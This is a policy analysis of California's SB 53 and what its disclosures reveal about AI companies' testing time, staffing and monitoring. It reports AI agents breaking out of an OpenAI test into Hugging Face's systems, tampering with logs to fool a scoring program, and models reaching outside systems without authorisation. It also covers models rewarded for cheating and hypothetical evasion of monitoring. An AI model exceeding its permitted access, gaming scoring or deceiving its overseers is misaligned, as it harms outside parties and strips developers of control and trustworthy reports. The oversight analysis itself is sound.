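| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Apollo: 3 days; none reported for the others | Near-final (Apollo) | No headcount; about 200,000 GPU-hours for part of one programme | UK AISI's agentic monitoring tests |
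| GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | None reported | None reported | None reported | Tests for "Critical" biological capability |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The entry for Opus 4.6 shows that a third party can take part in testing without giving a formal assessment. Apollo received one version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. It then declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Anthropic disclosed this, but a less candid company could truthfully have listed Apollo among its outside evaluators without mentioning that it had declined.

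Equivalent figures for the 2026 releases of Google, Meta and xAI are unconfirmed. Meta's are the most important to check because of the promise in its framework. Google was vague in its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, writing that outside testers had the model for "a number of weeks".

### What follows from a test window

A stated window sets an upper limit on the time an evaluator had with the model before release. Apollo spent at most three days testing Astra under that arrangement. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the US government's evaluators had a one-week window that included at least two or three days of attacks on the model. The gap between first access and launch is an even less reliable measure of testing time. Apollo first got access to Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch, but has indicated that its testing window was shorter. Some testing continues after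 launch, as it did for GPT-4o in 2024.

Readers also have to check whether testing time is given in working days or calendar days. OpenAI wrote that METR's work on its o3 and o4-mini models took 15 days, while METR wrote that it took three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days, but a reader who saw only one of them could misjudge the testing time by almost a week.

As with Alder's tester-weeks, limiting the number of days does not limit the total effort. Apollo's three days allow six person-days for a team of two and sixty for a team of twenty. Automation widens the range further. One of Apollo's tests used 30,000 runs, more than any team could carry out by hand in three days. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task and looked for falsified data in 10,000 ordinary runs. The other 20,000 were control runs in which the instructions explained the harm that false data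 would do.

A short testing window alone does not show that a company rushed. The evaluator may have tested earlier versions and need to check only what changed. Several evaluators may have worked at the same time, so that six ten-day tests took ten days in total instead of sixty. A company may also limit access for security, since longer access and more users create more chances for someone to steal the model.

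The new model may also pose little new risk. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company wrote that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed. If that is right, lighter testing of Opus 5 could have been sensible. (Whether Anthropic did test it more lightly is another matter, and the comparison doesn't settle it.)

But these explanations have limits, and automation is the weakest of them in Apollo's case. Apollo could run tens of thousands of tests on Astra in three days and still thought that was too little time to draw firm conclusions. With Opus 4.6, it lacked time to develop experiments. People still have to design tests, read the strange results and decide what to test next, and more chips do little to speed that up.

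The best evidence that time limited testing is a statement to that effect from the evaluators. Apollo and AISI both made such statements about Astra, which OpenAI published. They support the claim that some outside testing of Astra was too short for the evaluators to reach firm conclusions. They don't show that OpenAI cut short a longer planned testing period, or that a launch date was the reason for the limited time. AISI might, for instance, have had few staff available that month.

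SB 53 doesn't specify how much time evaluators should get, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as miclchen quotes it, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Apollo's three days with Astra come to at most 15% of that. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's own staff also tested the model and may have had far longer, but it provides an outside standard for judging claims that a company gave evaluators little time.

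A report's length is a poor measure of testing effort, because a company can publish one table from a month of tests or pages of sample answers from a single afternoon. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi called OpenAI's report on that model "stingy" beside Anthropic's "giant doorstops". That may be a fair complaint about disclosure, but it is not evidence about testing. The Astra report also grew after the release, when OpenAI added appendices on Luna, on another model called GPT-6 Sol, and on an agent product called dots. The report mentions Apollo's three days in only one sentence, though this is probably its most informative fact about outside testing time.

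### What a series of reports adds

Many of these difficulties are smaller when the same evaluator repeatedly tests one company's models. The evaluator's methods and staffing may still change, but readers are no longer comparing a biology laboratory's work with that of a team that studies deception.

AISI's work with Anthropic is the clearest example. In September 2025, AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, which Anthropic described as fairly short notice. AISI began testing Opus 4.5 on 13 November and had eight days. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it had three working days. If Anthropic counted calendar days in November, those eight days included six working days, so AISI's testing time halved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

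AISI went on to test Opus 5 and judged it capable of attacking small business networks with weak security once it was already inside them, according to findings quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the July report. However, citing a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, Ticong (2026) writes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September release.

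Readers would not see this change in outside testing from any single report. In its release report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Losing a government evaluator at the same time looks bad, but outside testing did not stop. Anthropic reported in June that METR had tested its models for that release, and METR tested them again in September. The sequence of events is consistent with Anthropic wanting to save time, or with a disagreement with AISI about access or security.

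SB 53 would not have required disclosure of this either. A developer must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to name an evaluator it turned away.

By contrast, METR's testing windows for OpenAI models grew and then shrank somewhat, according to METR's own figures. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, seven days with an early version of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and about three weeks with o3 and o4-mini that April. It again had about three weeks with GPT-5 that summer, then two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The difference between METR's three weeks on GPT-5 and Apollo's three days on Astra doesn't show that OpenAI slashed outside testing, because the two organisations do different work.

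A series of reports can also show changes in who does which work. In April, OpenAI listed AISI's testing of cyber safeguards in the table of contents of its GPT-5.5 report. In the Astra report, OpenAI presents AISI's work on alignment and monitoring, and credits the four private firms with the dedicated attempts to break the safeguards. Perhaps OpenAI moved AISI to a problem that had become more urgent, or AISI chose the work itself. AISI may also have tested the safeguards again without being mentioned in that part of the report.

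Readers could compare testing times across Alder's models only if Alder routinely published them. If it had reported eight weeks of testing for its previous model and three for the new one, readers would see the drop on launch day and could ask why. They still couldn't tell whether Alder had rushed the launch or the new model had needed less testing. If Alder left the figure out this time, careful readers would notice, but nothing on the list of required contents would oblige Alder to put it back.

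## What do the confidential risk summaries add?

Alder's engineers could use a new model to write code and run experiments for six months before launch without Alder having to publish a transparency report on it. The internal-use summary is the only regular filing that covers what a company found when it examined such use.

Those months matter because a company's own staff often get its most powerful models first. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect that the models companies use internally will usually be more capable than those on sale, and may have fewer safeguards. They wrote after OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, one unreleased, and OpenAI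 had switched off some safeguards for the test.

### What triggers a summary

A company has to send a summary only if it has done an assessment, and even very heavy use of a model doesn't trigger the duty by itself. The law covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a two-page memo should count as much as a six-month study. But the law doesn't define "assessment" or "internal use". The second gap matters in cases like the Hugging Face breach, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models, because a company in that position could argue that testing a model is different from using it.

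A developer can replace the default three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule", and the law doesn't say what is reasonable or require OES to approve the choice. If Alder chose to file every December, officials might wait eleven months to hear about a risk Alder assessed in January. Alder could defend that schedule by saying it trains only one major model a year.

The law doesn't list what a summary must contain either. Alder could apparently meet its duty with a paragraph saying that it had assessed the risk of sabotage by its model and found it low. Alder wouldn't have to say who did the work, how long they had, or whether they had asked for more time.

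### How OES handles the summaries

OES receives the summaries through a confidential online portal. Around the time the law took effect, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for company lawyers, reported that OES had not yet released its reporting system and was giving out contact details instead. By August 2026, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page linked to the portal.

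Cal OES's public instructions are brief. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* lists the two kinds of report the agency accepts and quotes the statutory sentence on summaries. The agency writes on the same page that "standardized" reporting is necessary, but it gives no template, minimum length or list of questions. The form inside the portal may require more.

OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. They are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which otherwise lets anyone request a state agency's records, so OES could refuse a journalist who asked for Alder's. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that an earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public.

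There are reasonable arguments for keeping the summaries confidential. Describing how a model might evade its developer's monitoring could help someone make that happen, and a company may write more frankly if rivals can't read the result. But confidentiality doesn't explain why the law requires OES to do so little with the summaries. Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests, yet the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, gives OES more to do with them.

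| Rule | Critical safety incident report | Internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|
| Required contents | Four items | None listed |
| Must OES review it? | Yes, if it comes from a developer | No stated duty |
| May OES send it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies? | Yes | No stated power |
| Does it feed into an annual report from 2027? | Yes, in anonymised form | No |
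| Exempt from the Public Records Act? | Yes | Yes |

The law doesn't forbid OES staff to read every summary, and they may well do so. They could perhaps also show one to the Attorney General's office if someone there needed to know. But the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, has no automatic access to these filings.

Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict the sharing of such information. They think assessments of internal use and unreleased models are perhaps the most likely sources of information relevant to national security. They also think a state agency with limited authority may be unable to do much with these assessments. These are strong reasons to share the summaries more widely within government, if the summaries contain useful information.

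### Who has filed?

Through November 2026, OES does not appear to have published how many summaries it has received or which companies sent them. Publishing only the count would reveal no trade secrets, and the text of the law does not seem to forbid it.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, also expressed doubt at a hearing on the Hugging Face breach on 10 August 2026: "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Her remark, reported by the news site Mission Local, was about the whole law. It overstates the uncertainty about some of the duties, since anyone could read the frameworks and release reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had published by then. It is also not evidence that any company broke the law.

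Her doubt is hard to resolve for the summaries because outsiders can't tell how many OES has received, if any. A company that had assessed its internal use every quarter and kept to the default schedule would have sent about three by the end of September. Even a count of zero would be ambiguous, because companies might have broken the law, chosen a longer schedule, or made no assessments to summarise.

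### The incentive to assess less

Arnold and Llerena worry about the last of those possibilities. They argue that if a company has to report only when it assesses a risk, and no rule sets a minimum for the assessment, the company has an incentive to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. They don't name SB 53 at that point, but its duty to summarise "any assessment" fits the description.

Suppose Alder wonders whether its new model could disable the monitoring on Alder's own servers. It could assign four people to study this for six weeks. If they found that the model sometimes succeeded, Alder would have to tell the state. It could instead ask one manager to spend an afternoon reviewing an older model's results, and then report that the risk looked low. Or it could do nothing and have nothing to report. The most careful option takes the most staff time and produces the most awkward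 filing.

It is uncertain how strong the incentive is. Confidentiality weakens it, because a bad finding sent to OES does not make headlines. Alder also has its own reasons to find out whether a model can sabotage its servers. But a thorough assessment leaves a record of what the company knew, which could matter to state investigators. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, accuses the company of testing models "it knew to be dangerous". A cautious lawyer might read that as a reason to write less down, though a company that never assessed the risk would have trouble claiming that it took care.

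SB 53 partly addresses the problem, because a developer's binding framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If Alder's framework promises an assessment before staff use a new model widely, Alder must do the assessment or break its framework, and the assessment will require a summary.

This works much better against skipped assessments than against weak ones, because a framework can be vague about internal use. If Alder had promised only to assess internal use "as appropriate", the manager's afternoon might be enough to keep that promise. Even a firmer promise can leave long gaps between assessments. If the yearly risk assessment in xAI's framework covers internal use, xAI must produce an assessment to summarise each year, but it could have nothing to send in the other three quarters.

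Arnold and Llerena propose correcting the incentive with minimum requirements for assessments. California's recommendations of 18 November are similar. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing during training and development as well as deployment. Under such rules, Alder could no longer decide alone how thoroughly to assess a model that only its staff were using.

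Regular summaries have one advantage over release reports. Arnold and Llerena cite an argument from METR and other evaluators that periodic reporting reduces the pressure to rush assessments before a launch. Alder lost five weeks of testing because it had promised customers a date. A quarterly review of internal use also has a deadline, but missing it by two weeks doesn't delay a product.

### What voluntary reports let outsiders guess

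Companies sometimes voluntarily publish material on the same subject. Anthropic, for example, publishes Risk Reports, and in September it raised its public estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour.

If that estimate covered Anthropic's own use of its models, SB 53 required the company to send OES a summary of the assessment behind it. An outsider who reads any Risk Report that assesses internal use can likewise infer that a confidential summary should exist and roughly when it was due. The main conclusion is probably the same in the report and the summary, because a company would take a serious legal risk by telling the state something different from what it told the public.

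OpenAI's pause in internal work with Astra supports a weaker guess, since it suggests that someone had assessed the danger of continuing. If that assessment concerned catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to send OES a summary of it.

The confidential summary could be more or less detailed than what the company publishes. A company might give OES security details that it cut from the public text, but the law requires only a summary, so it might instead send a few paragraphs copied from a much longer public report. It is unconfirmed how far Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal use, or whether any of them gives staff numbers or hours. If a company publishes nothing on the subject, outsiders have no basis for guessing what its summary contains.

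### What an official could learn about resources

An OES official might learn a good deal from a year of one company's filings. Suppose Alder's first summary mentioned four people working for six weeks, and its third mentioned one person working for two days. The official would have Alder's own account of a fall in staff and time, but only because Alder had volunteered those figures.

Without them, the official could still notice that Alder had stopped assessing a risk it used to assess. A dated letter moving Alder from a three-month schedule to a yearly one would be another sign. Neither would prove a safety resource trade-off, since Alder might have studied one model thoroughly in the spring and had no new model to study in the autumn. To find out, the official would need the full assessment or the staffing records, and the law's provisions on OES give the office no express power to demand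 either.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that one of the November recommendations would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The figure would cover development, but an official who also knew how much computing power went into monitoring that work could compare the two and repeat the comparison a year later. Legislators could propose bills starting on 7 December. It is unconfirmed whether the public would see the figure.

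For now, the summaries give the public no information about resources. If Alder stopped assessing its own use of its models, outsiders would probably find out only if a whistleblower came forward or state investigators obtained the records and made them public.

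## Which safety incidents must be reported?

An event triggers the duty to report an incident, so Alder can't avoid reporting by never assessing the risk, as it can with an internal-use summary. If Alder's model injures someone after only three weeks of testing, Alder may have to tell the state within days.

The Legislature wanted these reports mainly to help officials respond to danger. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the Legislature's finding that timely reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when threatening capabilities emerge. Officials dealing with a runaway model need to know what it is doing more urgently than how many people were supposed to be watching it, and the law doesn't require developers to report that number.

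### The four kinds of incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any one of these:

1. Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

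The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of Alder's most dangerous model, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident, but it would become one if it led to a single injury. Arnold and Llerena read the second kind as requiring much greater harm, on the scale of a catastrophic risk.

An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025. Stealing model weights counted even if nobody was hurt, loss of control counted if it damaged "rights in money or property", and deception counted without proof that it increased catastrophic risk.

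The July text would also have required developers to state in their release reports the "time and extent of predeployment access" they gave outside evaluators under contract. The final law requires them to state only the extent of third-party involvement. The bargaining over SB 53 therefore removed one disclosure about testing time, though that disclosure would not have shown how long Alder's own staff spent on tests.

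### What the state receives

Developers have 15 days from discovering a reportable incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law doesn't define "discovering", so a company and the state could disagree about whether the deadline runs from the first odd log entry or from when an engineer worked out what it meant.

The law requires only four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. The report can therefore be very short. Alder could write, "On 3 May our model hid its actions from staff and disabled the monitoring on our servers. This qualifies as dangerous deception of the developer. The model was in internal use." Those three sentences appear to cover all four items. Alder would not have to explain how long the monitoring was down, who was on duty or whether anyone had warned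 that this might happen. If it later learned more, it could amend the report but would not have to.

Members of the public can also report incidents, so a company attacked by another developer's model could file its own report, though OES would not have to review it. Neither that report nor the developer's would be open to public records requests. Before sharing a report with other parts of government, OES or the Attorney General must consider risks such as the exposure of trade secrets.

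The public is most likely to learn about the reports from OES's annual summary. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of agency reports, confirms that the first summary is due on 1 January 2027. The list has a column for a link to each report, so the public will probably be able to read the summary. However, OES must anonymise and aggregate the information, which is hard to do informatively with so few frontier developers. If OES had reviewed only one incident, it would have no others to combine it with, and even a brief description might identify the company.

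A federal reporting rule could leave OES with less to summarise. According to the text on Counsel Stack, OES may designate a federal rule as equivalent to California's and let developers follow it instead, even if it does not require them to report anything to California.

### Did the Hugging Face breach qualify?

Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that agents it was testing internally were responsible. If the breach was reportable, OpenAI's report was due no later than 5 August.

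The first and third definitions don't fit because no death or injury was reported. The second doesn't fit either because, according to Arnold and Llerena, the financial harm was limited. However, the breach resembled two kinds of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and an escape from the developer's control.

That leaves the fourth definition, and the breach would have to satisfy every part of it. Arnold and Llerena found it "far from clear" whether the breach did. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but when they wrote in July, the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

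Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published more evidence on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents had tried to tamper with logs. This strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle it, because he describes the tampering as part of an effort to trick the program that scored the test. OpenAI could argue that a scoring program is not one of its "controls or monitoring".

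The exception for evaluations is also open to argument. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a July news report, claims that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that reading looks too broad. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this part of the definition.

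They consider materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest requirement to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities make its actions potentially more harmful, and a breach with limited losses and no injuries is far less severe than mass casualties. But one could argue that agents able to attack an outside company without instructions have demonstrated the kind of danger the law addresses. The law does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase, so neither argument is clearly right.

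OES took the position that the breach did not have to be reported. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, testified on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The quote doesn't show which part of the definition he thought was missing. He also testified 16 days before the outside investigators published their findings, so he may not have known about the logs. An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident would not be reportable.

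Snow's conclusion is defensible under the final text, but it would have been much harder to defend under the July 2025 version. That version did not require the deception to demonstrate increased catastrophic risk, and damage to Hugging Face's property might have been enough to make the loss of control reportable.

Mission Local reported that SB 53 also did not cover incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to outside systems. OES's first annual summary could therefore omit the best-known AI incidents of the year. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needs to secure.

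### What the public learned about OpenAI's monitoring

OES did not consider the breach reportable, so much of what the public knows about it comes from OpenAI and the investigators it invited in. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes a 91-page report from the investigators and a 38-page report from OpenAI, which covered a longer period in less depth. Both reports contain far more than SB 53 would have required.

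The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. According to Wijk and colleagues, their review covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The Indian Express says it covered one week, probably because the investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

The larger limit was on the questions the investigators could ask. According to Mission Local, they agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how effective its safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They also agreed not to judge whether OpenAI had acted appropriately given what it knew and when. Judging whether OpenAI had put enough people on monitoring would require answers to these questions.

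The dates matter too. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity. The earliest came in late May, about a month before the period under review began, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board.

If the team at OpenAI had raised an alarm in May and nobody had been free to investigate, that would be good evidence that monitoring was short of staff. If a well-staffed team had investigated and wrongly decided the activity was harmless, the problem would have been poor judgement. The table lists the facts that would help distinguish these cases. "Unconfirmed" means OpenAI or the investigators may have published the fact.

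| Fact about monitoring | What it could show | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people watching the agents, and their hours | The level of staffing | Unconfirmed |
| Share of the agents' activity that people or software checked | Whether monitoring covered the work | Unconfirmed |
| Time between the first warning and OpenAI's response | Delay, whatever its cause | Partial: a team saw some activity in late May; OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July |
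| What happened to the May warning | Whether staff lacked time or misjudged it | Unconfirmed; before the period under review |
| Requests for more staff or computing power, and the replies | Whether managers knew of a shortage | Unconfirmed |
| Earlier plans and budgets for monitoring | Whether OpenAI had moved resources away | Unconfirmed |

At least seven weeks passed between the May observation and OpenAI's announcement. KQED adds that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests. These facts suggest that OpenAI's monitoring worked badly, but they don't show how much OpenAI was spending on it.

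Close readers of the two reports found little about the company's decisions. The blogger thezvi (2026) complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's own report lacked reflection on its decision making and safety culture. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the outside investigators' work but told Mission Local that it barely addressed OpenAI's organisational failures. This is unsurprising given what the investigators had agreed to leave out.

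METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring in a separate pilot review, and OpenAI received the 61-page report but the public received only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### Why an incident is weak evidence of a trade-off

A fuller incident report would help with some of this. Arnold and Llerena want to know how long a breach went unnoticed, whether the company's monitoring caught it, and whether similar events had happened before. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active and how training contributed to the agents' behaviour. But a company could answer all these questions without revealing how many people it had monitoring its models, or whether it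 had recently moved some of them to other work.

The outcome alone can't fill that gap, because well-resourced teams also fail. Suppose a fully staffed monitoring team at Alder would miss 1 dangerous event in 10, and an understaffed team would miss 2 in 10. An outsider who first thought there was a 25% chance that the team was understaffed should raise that to 40% after learning of one missed event. It would still be more likely that the team was fully staffed and missed the event by bad luck.

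If the problem is very hard, the same evidence counts for even less. Suppose the full team would miss 8 dangerous events in 10 and the understaffed team 9 in 10. One missed event should then move the outsider only from 25% to about 27%. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning applies to any incident in which more staff would have made little difference.)

There are signs that containing AI agents is this kind of problem. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that such behaviour is "a really difficult problem to defend against". Herbert-Voss now runs a security company and has a commercial interest in the subject, but others agree. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In a study of models from four large developers,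 METR had also documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. If companies with different safety budgets have similar failures, underspending at one of them is a less convincing explanation, though all of them could be spending too little.

The number of incidents a company reports is even harder to interpret. The duty to report begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models closely will find more to report. If Alder doubled its monitoring staff and twice caught its model deceiving them, its reports would look worse than those of a rival with no monitoring staff. This matters most for the fourth kind of incident, because successful deception may not injure anyone who would draw attention to it. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, but it sets no minimum amount of monitoring.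 The amendment OpenAI proposed in August would require monitoring during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Even proof that monitoring was understaffed would not establish a safety resource trade-off, since the team might always have been too small. A company may also weaken protections for reasons other than saving resources. For example, OpenAI switched off some safeguards before the Hugging Face breach to measure accurately what its models could do.

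Calvin's criticism comes closest to alleging a trade-off. He told Mission Local that OpenAI seemed to have had "red flags" and to have "continued business as usual". If managers considered stopping the tests in May or June but continued them to avoid a delay, they put development time ahead of safety. The Attorney General's investigation could uncover a record of such a decision, but OpenAI would not have to disclose it in a critical safety incident report.

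## Where do facts about safety budgets, staff and schedules come from?

Most public facts about how AI companies divide their resources come from blog posts, press reports and former employees. SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose how much they spend on safety, how many people work on it, how much computing power those people get or how long tests were meant to last. A company's revenue and the amount of computation it uses for training determine whether it counts as a large frontier developer under the law, but the filings don't have to state either figure.

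### What legislators considered

The Assembly privacy committee's summaries of the July and September 2025 bills include no proposed duty to disclose safety budgets, and neither does its list of amendments. The record therefore doesn't support the idea that someone proposed such a duty and lobbyists killed it.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, penalties under the vetoed SB 1047 could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offences. A court would have needed to know that cost to set the fine, but not what the developer spent on safety work.

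The July 2025 version of SB 53 came closer than the final law to requiring developers to disclose safety budgets, staff and schedules. Besides a disclosure about outside evaluators' time, which the final law dropped, it required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", whereas the final law requires them to describe how they approach each subject. It also required a schedule "specified in days" for publishing assessments of internal use, but not for carrying out tests.

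The third provision might have affected Alder. It would have required a developer whose release posed a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons for going ahead, how it reached the decision and any limitations in the assessments behind it. Those limitations would have included Alder's five missing weeks of testing. But Alder could have avoided the duty by concluding that its release posed no catastrophic risk, which is easier to conclude after a shorter test. The final law has no such provision, and the committee's later summary of the changes gives no specific reason for dropping it.

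*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which shaped the bill, also doesn't cover budgets. It names five areas where companies should be more open: data acquisition, safety practices, security practices, testing before release, and the effects of their models on the economy and society. Under testing, it recommends disclosing the "time and depth" of outside evaluators' access. It also argues in general terms that transparency should help outsiders understand why a company makes its key decisions and what costs and benefits those decisions have. That principle would cover Alder's decision to cut its tests, but the five areas don't include decisions about resources.

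Neither the committee nor the working group explains the omission. One possible reason is that SB 53 sets no standard for how much testing is enough, so officials would have had nothing to compare a budget with. Another is that the arguments in 2025 were about other things. When the committee compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act, a similar New York bill, it called that bill's independent audits arguably the most significant difference. The omission is weak evidence of what legislators wanted, since they may never have thought about safety budgets.

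### Missing facts and redacted facts

When a framework contains no staffing figure, SB 53 makes it possible, at least in principle, to tell whether the company removed the figure as a trade secret or never included one.

The text on Counsel Stack allows only "necessary" redactions, which the developer has to flag in the published version. Suppose Alder's framework promises eight weeks of testing, and Alder believes rivals could use the figure to predict its launches. It could publish the sentence with the number blacked out and a note citing trade secrets. Readers would then know that Alder had promised a specific period.

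If Alder never put a number in the framework, it would have no redaction to make or explain. Alder could also delete its internal project plan a week after the launch, because the duty to keep unredacted text for five years doesn't cover the plan.

Even a flagged redaction may tell readers little, because a company could argue that a label such as "number of security staff" would itself help an attacker. The committee notes that SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. SB 53's section on redactions does not include that power.

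### Anthropic's 150 engineers

The most specific staffing figure of 2026 appeared in a blog post, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). Anthropic wrote that it had temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

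This was a safety resource trade-off because it moved engineers and time from product work to security. The push began in early April. Anthropic explained that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model had become worth stealing.

The date of the secondment is easy to get wrong because the post was mainly about what Anthropic had done since July, when it disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company "is seconding" 150 engineers, as if the move were a response to those incidents. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* correctly described it as part of an earlier push. Most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work by early summer, so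 many of the 150 had probably gone back before the public heard about them.

The figure also leaves out how long people stayed. Anthropic gave the work 300 months of labour if the engineers spent two months on it on average, and 75 if they spent half a month. The post doesn't state how many of the engineers worked on security rather than reliability or privacy, how many researchers moved, or how large the security team was before.

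Even a complete count would not have shown whether the engineers were working on the right problem. Anthropic admits that the push overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. In a letter to the company about the incidents, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, noted that by Anthropic's own account the earliest one happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic was therefore moving engineers to security at about the time its models were breaking into outside systems unnoticed.

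Another passage in the post gives more detail about a shortage. Anthropic trains its models partly on simulated tasks, called environments, that reward a model for success. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and people had to judge each one that the automated checks flagged. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as rewarding the model for cheating, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

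Here Anthropic acknowledges that its development work had outgrown its safety checks, and it gives up some development time to catch up. This is better evidence of a trade-off than the 150 engineers, because Anthropic describes both the imbalance and the remedy. But it doesn't say how many reviewers it had before or after the freeze.

Anthropic chose what to publish. In his letter of 2 September, Casar complained that the company had not fully answered most of his earlier questions. One was whether anyone had been responsible for reviewing the test environments' network logs. SB 53 doesn't require a company to answer that staffing question.

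### What a training pause costs

Time is the other resource that companies have disclosed. After its July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting manual review at the end of August. In February, it had thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of learning to cheat.

OpenAI announced larger pauses after the Hugging Face breach. Besides the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, it held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, as Casar mentions. OpenAI has since said it restarted that run on 28 August. In September the Associated Press reported another pause, in the training of OpenAI's latest models, after the company disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

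Each pause delayed some development for the sake of safety. But the length of a pause doesn't show how much a company gave up, or whether safety teams gained anything beyond time. Suppose Alder stops a training run on 10,000 chips for two weeks, which frees 3.36 million chip-hours. Its announcement would read the same whether it used that time to test its safeguards, which would move a great deal of computing power to safety, or lent the chips to another team training a different model, which would move none.

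A pause may also delay a company less than it seems to. The company might already have been waiting for new chips, or its engineers might have been busy with another release. Outsiders would need the schedule from before the pause to measure the delay, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had to publish one.

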